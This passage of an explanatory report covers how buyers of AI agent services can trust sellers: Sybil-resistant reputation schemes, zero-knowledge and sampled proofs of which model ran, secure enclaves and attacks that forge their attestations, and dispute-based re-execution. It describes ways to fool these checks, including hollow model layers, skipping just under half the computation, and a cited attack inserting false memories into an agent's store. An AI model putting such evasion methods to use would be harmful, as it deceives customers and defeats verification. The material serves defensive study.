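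Ramji and colleagues prove that a fraudulent seller's rating can't exceed the amount its operator has paid to outsiders, however many accounts the operator creates. The proof assumes that the operator controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has paid the fraudulent seller. The proof therefore doesn't cover a seller that works honestly for months and then starts cheating. The operator may also have paid outsiders for a service it needed anyway, such as parcel tracking, in which case the rating costs it nothing extra.

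The basic version produces many ties because the buyer's own spending caps every seller's rating. The best-performing version widens the buyer's pipe according to how many customers connect the tracking service to the seller. With two such customers, the purchasing agent's $4 pipe can carry $8, and the honest seller's rating rises to 8. The fraudulent seller stays at 1 because the narrow pipes to its fake customers limit its rating.

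Anduin was tested on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days between March and August 2026. It calculated ratings from 90 days of payments, and the test checked which new seller each buyer paid next. Anduin ranked that seller first for 23.6% of buyers, in lists averaging 381 candidates. Ranking sellers by total usage put that seller first for only 3.7% of buyers.

A much simpler method did almost as well, at 23.2%. It counts how many customers of the buyer's existing sellers have also paid the candidate. Anduin's advantage over this method is that it costs far more to manipulate:

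| Attacker's goal | Counting shared customers | Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 tested buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| A place in the top 25 for all 813 | $50 | $554 |
| First place for the largest buyer only | $1.86 | $291 |

The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. The largest buyer has much less protection. It had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for 2.3% of that, or about $290. One fraudulent sale of a $400 report would more than recover the cost.

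The test covers only 813 of 136,646 buyers, an unusual group who came back within 30 days and tried an established seller they had never paid before. Ramji and colleagues removed payments that wallets made to themselves, but Ling and colleagues found that much x402 money also circulates among related wallets. So some of the choices that Anduin predicted may not have been real purchases.

A payment also shows only that somebody bought something. About half of all buyer–seller pairs had a single payment between them, so a customer who bought one useless report and never returned would count in the seller's favour. Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the amount paid, raised the share of rankings with the correct seller in first place to 25.5%. It also forces an attacker to wait, although the researchers couldn't put a dollar figure on that delay.

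### AgentValve

A purchasing agent can't tell from a rating how much money it can safely risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the rating with a limit on how much money honest buyers can have at risk with a group of suspect sellers at any one time.

In AgentValve, participants extend trust to one another in fixed amounts of money. Suppose the purchasing agent trusts the tracking service for $10, and the tracking service trusts the analysis agent for $4. To buy the $4 report, the purchasing agent submits this route to a smart contract. The contract checks that both links have enough capacity, pays the seller and reserves $4 on each link. Nobody else can use that capacity while it is reserved.

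If the purchasing agent reports that it is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link worth $4 from the purchasing agent to the seller. A complaint permanently destroys the reserved capacity. If the purchasing agent reports nothing before a deadline, the contract releases the capacity without adding a link.

Any route from an honest buyer to a dishonest group must include a link that an honest participant extended to a member of the group. The money at risk at one moment therefore can't exceed the combined capacity of those links. If those capacities add up to $20, the limit stays at $20 even if an operator creates 10,000 sellers that trust one another for $1,000 each.

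Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities. The money at risk stayed at the limit. Under two policies based on total positive feedback, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The result mainly confirms that the software matches the proof, since the researchers placed all the fakes behind a link of fixed size.

Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest participants by making false complaints. AgentValve limits this damage to a multiple of what those buyers have paid honest sellers. If routes can have up to ten links, the buyers can destroy at most nine dollars of capacity for each dollar they have paid.

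The protection also blocks honest trade. The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of at most about $12 between them. Even with the most generous settings they tested, only half went through, and for 44 the network didn't have enough capacity by any route. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser artificial networks. In the Ethereum data, 87% of transfers went to someone the sender had paid before, so a direct link would often exist, but the purchasing agent needs help most with sellers it has never paid.

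As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again, and this could easily happen with the shop's report. A seller behind a four-dollar link could sell one worthless report a week and collect $208 in a year.

### Separate records for separate tasks

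Even an honest record can mislead if the agent earned it on a different kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record, or card, for each type of task. Each card would also show how strictly the work was checked.

One example is a security audit for a financial program that holds $10 million. One candidate has fixed bugs in 500 jobs with a 92% success rate, but has done only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. A newer candidate has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single overall score would probably favour the first candidate. The proposed system would ignore the debugging jobs and choose the second, or demand a larger deposit from the first.

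The framework is conceptual, and Chishti and colleagues report no tests. Separate cards would also divide an agent's ratings, which is a problem when it has few. If the analysis agent has four ratings, two for delivery data and two for translation, a buyer of either service has only two to judge it by.

### The cost to honest newcomers

A new seller looks the same as a cheat that has just changed its name, so any measure that penalizes the cheat also penalizes the newcomer. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2001 proof by Friedman and Resnick that when new names are free, no arrangement sustains more cooperation than making newcomers "pay dues" by accepting worse treatment at first.

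Hu and colleagues also cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation score can treat all accounts alike and still resist Sybil attacks. The proof doesn't apply to Anduin and AgentValve because they treat accounts differently. Anduin starts from sellers the buyer already pays, and AgentValve starts from participants its designers assume are honest. A seller with no connection to these starting points has no standing, however good its work is.

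In Anduin, a new seller has no rating until a connected customer tries it, and a new buyer sees no ratings at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list, which gives some power back to whoever curates it. AgentValve charges newcomers a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity they start with. A seller could pay $4, complete small jobs and earn more capacity from satisfied buyers, but a seller starting with a $400 report would have to pay $400. Chishti and colleagues list larger deposits, restricted trial jobs and demonstration tasks as possible ways to admit newcomers, and leave the right balance to future research.

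### Whether a bad name can discipline an agent

All these methods depend on a reliable record of past conduct being useful. Hu and colleagues doubt this for agents built on language models. They argue that reputation keeps people honest through a feedback loop, in which others observe what someone does, reward or punish it, and so change what that person does next.

They list eight conditions for this loop. The person must keep the same identity, behave fairly consistently and deal with others repeatedly. Others must be able to observe what happened, and both the person and the community must remember it. A bad reputation must hurt the person, a new identity must be hard to get, and onlookers must learn from the punishment. According to Hu and colleagues, human bodies largely guarantee these conditions, because a person can't be in two places at once, start again as somebody else or easily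 forget a public disgrace.

An agent has no comparable anchor. Its operator can switch the model unnoticed, or replace the agent's instructions, tools or memory, while keeping the same name. New instructions can give even the same model a very different manner. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about older reputation algorithms such as EigenTrust, which assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code. An operator can also delete an agent with a bad reputation and start an identical copy under a new name in seconds.

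Punishment doesn't change the underlying model either, because its weights stay fixed while it works. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail for misconduct. The agent may write convincingly about regret, but the lesson is lost when the operator clears the conversation. Stored notes can preserve the lesson, but the operator can edit them and attackers can corrupt them. One attack they cite inserted false memories into an agent's store in 98.2% of attempts.

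The punishment can also fall on the agent's operator. Losing customers or having a deposit slashed gives the operator a reason to fix the agent, whether or not the model has learned anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes this more optimistic view, arguing that a damaged reputation limits future earnings and so gives agents an incentive to be reliable.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators accountable works for today's commercial services, but they expect it to work less well over time. As agents hire other agents, the person blamed may have had little control over what happened. Some agents may have no responsible person at all, for instance because another agent created them or their owner abandoned them. This is a serious problem for those agents, but it isn't a reason to reject operator accountability where an operator exists. Hu and colleagues explain that companies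 care about reputation because the people behind them can lose money or jobs, and the same can be true of an agent's operator.

The operator must still stand to lose more than it gains by cheating. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*. Suppose an agent with a good record receives $1,000 in prepaid orders a week, and its operator earns $100 of that by doing the work honestly. Keeping the money and delivering nothing would earn the operator $900 more that week. If it can rebuild the business under a new name in five weeks, earning nothing meanwhile, it gives up only $500, so cheating is profitable. If rebuilding takes twenty weeks, it gives up $2,000, which is more than the $900 it gained.

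A better reputation increases an agent's future income, but it also attracts more money that the operator could steal now. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the temptation to cheat grows as the agent's reputation improves. They also find that cheating is more tempting when the agent can keep much of its old reputation afterwards. Plain averages allow this, since an agent with 300 ratings of 95 that then receives one zero still averages 94.7. Deposits that grow with the value of current orders reduce the temptation, but they also make honest work more expensive.

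Ratings could help buyers choose an agent even if they didn't deter bad behaviour, just as reviews help people choose a kettle. Hu and colleagues answer a similar objection by noting that manufactured goods stay the same after someone reviews them, and that their makers are liable for defects. An agent can change overnight, and a good score may then lead buyers to trust it with more than they otherwise would.

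They conclude that governance should rely less on reputation and more on constraints that apply before an agent acts, along with continuous monitoring and automatic intervention. One of their proposals would tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggered a new evaluation and reset its reputation. They leave open how fine-grained this link should be. If every edit to the instructions reset the agent's reputation, an agent whose operator improved its instructions every week would never have more than a week's record.

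## Proving which model ran with zero-knowledge proofs

Hu and colleagues' proposal to tie an agent's identity to its model works only if customers can tell which model the operator runs. A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let the purchasing agent check which model wrote its report without running the model or seeing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

### Committing to a model

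Assume that the analysis agent's operator runs the model on its own machines. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before taking any orders, the operator computes a commitment to the model's weights and publishes it.
2. The purchasing agent sends a prompt, and the model answers it.
3. The operator computes a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this answer, and sends it with the report.
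4. The purchasing agent checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the published commitment.

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large amount of data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the operator can't change the data after committing to it, but can reveal values at chosen positions and prove that they match the fingerprint. One common method is a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes each small block of weights, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. If there are about a million blocks, the operator can prove what one contains by sending that block and 20 hashes.

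The operator has to publish the commitment where every customer sees the same one. Otherwise it could commit to the large model for customers who seem likely to check quality and to a small one for everybody else. A blockchain entry would prevent this, as would any other public log that nobody can edit without being noticed.

### A random check on a small calculation

Most of the computation in a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, is matrix multiplication. Suppose the input X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The operator claims their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

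Someone who holds all three matrices can check this without multiplying X by W. They pick two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and use them to collapse each row to a single number:

- W collapses to 5×3 + 6×5 = 45 and 7×3 + 8×5 = 61.
- X times those two numbers gives 1×45 + 2×61 = 167 and 3×45 + 4×61 = 379.
- Y collapses to 19×3 + 22×5 = 167 and 43×3 + 50×5 = 379.

The last two lines agree, so the claim passes. If the operator had written 23 instead of 22, Y's first row would have given 172 and the check would have failed. An operator that knew the random numbers in advance could have made two errors that cancel, such as a first row of (24, 19), which also gives 167. So the operator must commit to its answer before anyone draws the numbers. If each number comes from a billion possibilities, a wrong answer passes at most one time in a billion.

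The check takes 3n² multiplications for n-by-n matrices, while computing the product the standard way takes n³. For matrices this small, the check takes more multiplications than redoing the product, 12 compared with 8. At n = 1,000, the check takes 3 million and redoing the product takes a billion.

This check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, still requires the checker to have the weights. Proof systems avoid that with a protocol called sumcheck, which can be shown on the single entry 19 = 1×5 + 2×7. The operator draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line a(t) = 1 + t takes the input values 1 and 2 at t = 0 and t = 1, and b(t) = 5 + 2t takes the weights 5 and 7. Their product is

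g(t) = (1 + t)(5 + 2t) = 5 + 7t + 2t²

The operator sends g. The purchasing agent checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19, then picks a random t, say 10, and checks that g(10) = 275 matches a(10) × b(10) = 11 × 25. An operator that claimed 20 would have had to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t, so a random t would almost certainly reveal the false claim.

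The purchasing agent needs only the value 25, which the operator supplies with evidence that it matches the commitment. The agent never sees the weights 5 and 7. Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.

The number 25 still reveals a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge proof hides such values behind random masks. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system without masks and estimates that it would leak a company's secret weights after about 20,000 proofs.

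The two agents don't have to exchange messages in every round. The operator can derive each random number by hashing everything it has committed to so far, and the purchasing agent can recompute the hash. The operator then can't choose a number that suits it, although it can change its commitment slightly and try again for a more favorable one.

### From one product to a whole model

In a transformer, each layer's output is the next layer's input. The proof starts from the answer and works backwards. Sumcheck turns a claim about the last layer's output into claims about that layer's weights and input, and the claim about its input is also a claim about the previous layer's output. This repeats back to the first layer, where the purchasing agent can compare the claim about the input with the prompt, which it knows.

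Some steps aren't sums of products. For example, a transformer uses exponentials to decide how much attention to give each earlier word. These non-linear functions take many multiplications and additions to express, so proof systems put all valid pairs of inputs and outputs in a table. The operator proves that every pair it used is in the table. These proofs take a lot of computation because a model applies such functions so often. For one text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 700 billion table lookups.

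The table can also take up most of the proving time. In *NanoZK* (2026), quadrupling one component's width from 64 to 256 raised its proving time only from 4.8 to 5.4 seconds, because most of the work went into a table whose size didn't depend on the width.

Rounding causes a different problem. AI chips calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Both results are legitimate, but a proof needs one correct answer. A tiny difference can also change which word the model picks, and that can change every word after it.

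Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. Each rounding step needs its own proof, and the system must also prove that no number grew too large. The arithmetic behind a proof wraps around like a clock, returning to zero when it reaches a fixed prime number, which is about 2.1 billion in Sable. Without strict size limits, a cheat could shift a result by exactly that prime and still pass.

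Solberg compared the whole-number and original versions of one 32-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and found that they agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The mismatch may matter less than it seems, since the converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the operator must use the whole-number version to answer customers, because a proof about that version doesn't cover the original's output.

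### What a proof costs in late 2026

The first zero-knowledge proof systems for language models were very slow. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens. A year later, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) took about 22 seconds for GPT-2, a very small model by the standards of the time.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second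 on one data-centre GPU, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

Proving with FlashProve is still far slower than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at about 71 to 93 times the time needed to process the prompt, per GPU. The ratio would probably be lower for a long answer, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once but writes its answer one token at a time.

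| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 71 to 93 times (prompt processing) | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof without a GPU | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
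| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve also needs a one-time setup. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Proofs of this size take too much computation for every computer on a blockchain to check. Somebody would have to check them elsewhere and post the result, which is one use ERC-8004's designers intended for the Validation Registry.

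Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't verify random sampling, which many services use to vary their answers, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable, by contrast, covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random sampling.

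Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the FlashProve protocol is sound and hides the weights. Customers would normally check proofs with a separate C++ program, which agreed with a slower checker written in Lean on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

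#### Where the time goes

Xia, Xu and Wang measured six proof systems and found that the slowest step depends on the proof system and the length of the input. As the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the time needed to open the commitment to the fixed weights hardly changed, while the work on intermediate values grew. These measurements come from proofs of fine-tuning, a form of additional training, but an operator proving short answers could face the same fixed delay. The operator could spread that time over many customers by proving their requests together. FlashProve reaches its speed with batches of 24, each of which takes nearly four minutes.

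Memory is another limit. A proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and these take up far more space than the model. Xia, Xu and Wang found that a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory could not prove one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model, but one with 80 gigabytes could. AI chips are also built for calculations with short, imprecise numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on longer ones. A chip that speeds up one step may therefore help little if the next step or the memory limits the overall speed.

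#### Whether the shop could afford one

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or 1.6% of the report's four-dollar price. The file's length is a bigger obstacle. If each of the 40,000 deliveries takes up 20 tokens, the file has 800,000 tokens, nearly fifty times the longest text Solberg tested.

A sensible operator would have the model write a short database query, run it on the 40,000 rows with ordinary software, and then have the model describe the results, instead of giving it the whole file. Proofs of both model calls would fit within Sable's limits. But they wouldn't show that the software ran the query correctly or on the shop's complete file, so the operator would need a separate proof for that step.

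### Checking a random sample

An operator that wants to keep its fast floating-point software must also serve the whole-number version to use FlashProve or Sable. Alternatively, it could record the floating-point calculation and prove that randomly chosen parts of it are correct.

The versions that need the least computation give up some of the cryptographic guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator reveals the values along a path through the network. Committing to the full record took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method relies on different models producing distinguishable values, and it reveals some of the weights.

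FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026 by Song, an independent researcher, is more ambitious. While the model answers, the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. The operator commits to this record and proves that a random selection of blocks is correct, with a small allowance for rounding. Each check starts from the recorded inputs of that block, so rounding errors from earlier blocks don't build up. Song tested the allowance on about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks, and none were rejected.

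If a share s of the calculation is bad and the operator has to prove k random samples, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Blocks that require more computation are more likely to be sampled, so s is a share of the total computation. Ten samples catch a cheat 99.9% of the time if half the work is bad, but only 65% of the time if a tenth is bad.

Ten samples wouldn't be enough in practice, because the operator derives the random selection from its own commitment. The operator could keep changing the commitment slightly until the selection misses every bad block. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, about 18 billion billion, and still requires a cheat's overall chance of success to be less than one in a trillion. At s = 0.5, this takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total.

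A lighter mode takes the random seed from an outside source after the operator has committed to its record. It needs only 153 samples but accepts a higher risk of about one in a million. In this mode, Song produced a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters in 450 seconds of GPU time. Including the other preparation, the work took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Sampling hasn't yet reduced proving time relative to the time it takes to run the model, even for a model hundreds of times smaller than the one in FlashProve's test. The main advantage of sampling is that the operator can keep its normal software.

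Song suggests committing to every answer but proving only a random 1%, to keep the total cost near that of running the model. The threat of an audit then has to deter cheating on the other 99%, which requires large deposits or valuable future business, as any random audit does.

#### Just under half can be wrong

FlashProve-Next guarantees detection only when the share of work skipped or replaced is above a threshold, which is one half by default. An operator could skip just under half of the calculation on every answer, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. In the shop's report, the replaced tokens could include the name of every supplier.

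Song argues that common ways of saving money go well beyond the threshold. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. In one test, storing the weights with fewer digits made blocks accounting for 68% of the cost wrong, and under FlashProve-Next's stricter rule every block counts as wrong. Mixing two models token by token would require the operator to keep both loaded.

This account is fair for lazy cheating but doesn't cover cheats designed around the check. Song describes one that erases most of the model's internal record of the prompt partway through the network. Song estimates that it could avoid about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% of the calculation counts as bad. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers, and FlashProve-Next isn't designed to prevent it.

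Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth would catch more selective cheating, but it raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for proving by a factor of about 6.6.

### A small model in a large shell

A customer may also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct proof. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) shows how an operator can pass off a small model as a large one.

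Suppose the operator publishes the architecture of an 80-layer model, meaning the number and size of its layers, but keeps the weights secret and publishes only a commitment to them. It then puts a 20-layer model in 20 of those layers and fills the other 60 with weights that do nothing. This is easy in a transformer because each layer adds its result to its input. If the last weights in each part of a layer are all zero, the layer passes its input on unchanged.

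The operator can skip those 60 layers when it answers, since it already knows what they do. It can still produce a valid proof if a customer demands one, because the committed 80-layer model would give the same answer. The proof shows that the answer is correct for the committed weights, but not how much work the operator did to find it. Gong and colleagues call this the effort gap. They also describe a way to make layers look wider than they are by confining the real calculation to a small part of each one.

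The attack saves money on producing answers, so it is most attractive when the operator proves answers only occasionally. The operator can also charge more for a supposedly large model. Customers might notice that the model performs poorly, but they can't tell from the proof.

The attack affects services that keep their weights private and ask customers to infer a model's quality from its published size, but not models with public weights. With Sable, for instance, anyone can download an open model, compute its commitment and compare it with the operator's. The two would differ if the operator had added 60 empty layers. Gong and colleagues also exclude from the attack's scope services that tie the commitment to a known reference model. An independent evaluator could provide that reference by testing a model and publishing the commitment to the version it tested.

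Song responds to the attack by no longer relying on model size. FlashProve-Next is designed to hide the architecture, and customers rely instead on the developer's official commitment. This protects them from a reseller that swaps in another model. It doesn't protect them if the developer itself has committed to a hollow model, although there is then no advertised size to mislead them.

### What the shop would learn

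Suppose the purchasing agent receives its report with a valid Sable proof, and the commitment matches the open model that the analysis agent advertised. The shop owner then knows that this model, in its whole-number version, produces exactly this text from this prompt. The operator can't have substituted a cheaper model or edited the supplier names afterwards.

The proof doesn't show that the report blames the right suppliers or that the operator kept the delivery file private. If someone had trained the model to favour a particular parts company, the proof would confirm that the biased model ran.

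## Checking computation with secure hardware or by running it again

A zero-knowledge proof is slow to produce, and the operator still has to read the shop's delivery file to run the model. A secure enclave can hide the file from the operator by isolating the program in hardware, and it runs the model at close to normal speed. Another option is to have somebody else run the same job and compare the results.

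### How an enclave shows what it ran

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that enclaves separate three roles: running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In the shop's case, the analysis agent's operator runs the server, a company such as Intel or AMD secures the chip, and the shop keeps control of its file. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator loads a program into the enclave, including the software that runs the model and a hash of the model's weights. The processor hashes everything it loads, and the result is called the measurement.
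2. The purchasing agent sends a random number. The enclave generates a new key pair and returns the public key with an attestation, in which the processor signs the measurement, the public key and the random number. The purchasing agent checks the attestation, encrypts the delivery file with that key and sends it.
3. The program decrypts the file inside the enclave and runs the model. The processor then signs the measurement again, this time with a hash of the request and the report.
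4. The purchasing agent checks this signature against a certificate from the chip maker and recomputes the hash of the request and report. It also compares the measurement with one computed from the program's published code.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation. The last comparison works only if outsiders can build exactly the same file from the published code.

Large models run on GPUs, and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode with its own attestation. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that this mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and large models and long texts by almost nothing. Most of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU.

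The shop still has to trust several parties:

- **The chip maker** designs the enclave and certifies the keys that sign attestations.
- **The firmware's authors** write the low-level software that starts the machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, Google publishes the firmware file for its confidential machines but not the source code. Customers can check that Google's file is running, but can't easily find out what it does.
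- **The host** controls physical access to the server, and usually all the software outside the enclave.
- **The program's author** may have made a mistake or added a feature that sends the delivery file elsewhere. Somebody has to read the code to find out.

An attestation also does not show which machine the customer is connected to, although it identifies the software. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the customer noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven methods the researchers tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

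### Attacks since late 2025

Early enclaves on personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, chip makers gave up some safeguards. One result is that the same data stored at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who can watch the memory traffic can recognise repeated values.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this weakness to extract an attestation key from fully updated Intel servers by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Anyone with the key can sign a false attestation on any computer. The team also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own, which let them run GPU jobs without an enclave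 and still pass the checks.

The analysis agent's operator could use the same method to run a cheap model on an unprotected server while attesting that it ran the advertised one. The operator could also read the delivery file. If the cheaper model saved two dollars a report, the savings would cover the cost of the equipment within 500 reports.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer physical attack, in which a device makes memory discard updates so that the processor continues with old data. The paper compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, where nobody can tell that the latest line is missing. Using parts that cost $159, the researchers gave a machine they controlled the measurement of a trusted one, and Intel's processor signed the false measurement. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit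 to install the device.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious host read and change the protected memory of AMD servers, or forge valid attestations. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a second attack, Skyfall, that also exposes data on AMD servers. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to use software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

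The chip makers respond differently to physical and software attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD doesn't plan a fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for a different flaw that requires physical access, though the company considered that one out of scope too. AMD does treat software flaws as its responsibility. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for instance, announces fixes for a flaw that a malicious administrator could exploit.

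### When a stranger owns the server

Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable if the server is in a large cloud company's data centre, with guards, cameras and biometric locks. A rogue technician could still get in, but would risk dismissal and prosecution to obtain somebody else's data. Leaving them out is much less reasonable if the analysis agent's operator keeps the server at home, because the operator has unlimited time with the hardware and profits directly from cheating.

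An ordinary Intel attestation doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google's published firmware, which anyone can download and start on their own Intel server. The resulting attestation looks like one from Google's data centre. An employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, wrote the post and accepts that the criticism applies to Ritual as well.

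This is a particular problem for blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid attestation. WireTap describes an attack on older Intel servers that used a forged attestation to join the test network of the blockchain Secret and obtain the secret that protects its users' data. It recommends that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. According to the same post, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail already had further entry checks or added them.

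One such check is a signed statement from the data centre that it controls a particular processor. Amazon and Microsoft provide something similar on their clouds. Intel has published a format that any hosting company could use, but the necessary tools weren't available when the post appeared. A project called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm where a machine is. These checks make forgery harder, but they also let a few hosting companies or witnesses decide who can take part, which many of these networks were designed to avoid.

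Using several operators makes false results easier to catch, but it also gives more parties access to the data. If five operators run the shop's analysis, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but all five hold the delivery file and any of them could leak it.

### Accepting a result unless someone objects

Comparing results can work without special hardware. The version that needs the least computation, called optimistic verification, accepts every result by default and reruns only those that somebody disputes. The analysis agent delivers its report, publishes hashes of the request and the report, and locks a deposit. During a fixed challenge window, anyone with the necessary data can rerun the job. If the results differ, the challenger adds its own deposit and opens a dispute. Whoever is wrong loses their deposit.

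The shop can read the report immediately, but the operator's deposit has to stay locked until the window closes. If the shop discovers the fraud a day later, the deposit may be gone.

Somebody also has to decide who is right. A smart contract can't rerun a language model, but it can check a single step. Suppose for simplicity that the analysis took 16 steps, and that each side has committed to a hash of its working data after every step. The two sides agree on the starting data and disagree on the result. The contract repeatedly compares their hashes at the midpoint of the range still in doubt:

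| Round | Compare hashes after step | Do they match? | Steps still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Yes | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | No | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | Yes | 11 and 12 |
| 4 | 11 | No | 11 |

Both sides accept the data after step 10, so only step 11 needs checking. Suppose step 11 calculates 1×5 + 2×7, and the operator recorded the result as 20. The contract does the calculation, gets 19 and takes the operator's deposit. For this check, the contract needs only the four numbers and short proofs that they belong to the data both sides accepted.

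Each round halves the range, so a computation with a billion steps needs 30 rounds. Both sides must have time to respond in each round, so at an hour per round, the dispute could last 30 hours. Verde, a dispute system for machine learning, also narrows disagreements to a small piece of the calculation. Song points out that such systems need at least one honest party to have run the program.

### Getting two machines to agree exactly

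This procedure fails if rounding leads two honest machines to different results. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of small processors, and the rounding can change with the order in which it combines their partial sums. That order can depend on the chip, the software version and how many other requests the GPU is handling. An honest operator could then lose its deposit over a rounding difference.

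*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Eigen Labs that removes these differences. Everyone who runs or checks a request must use the same type of GPU and identical software. The system adds numbers in a fixed order and records the random seed that determines which words the model picks.

The team tested this with 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Across 10,000 runs, the hashes of the prompt, the model's internal scores and its answer always matched. They still matched when the team changed the number of requests processed together by 20% or ran other jobs on the same GPUs. The changes made the model about 1.8% slower. During testing, the team traced some mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on error correction.

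Results from an H100 never exactly matched those from an older A100. Checkers therefore need the same kind of GPU as the operator for as long as customers can dispute a result.

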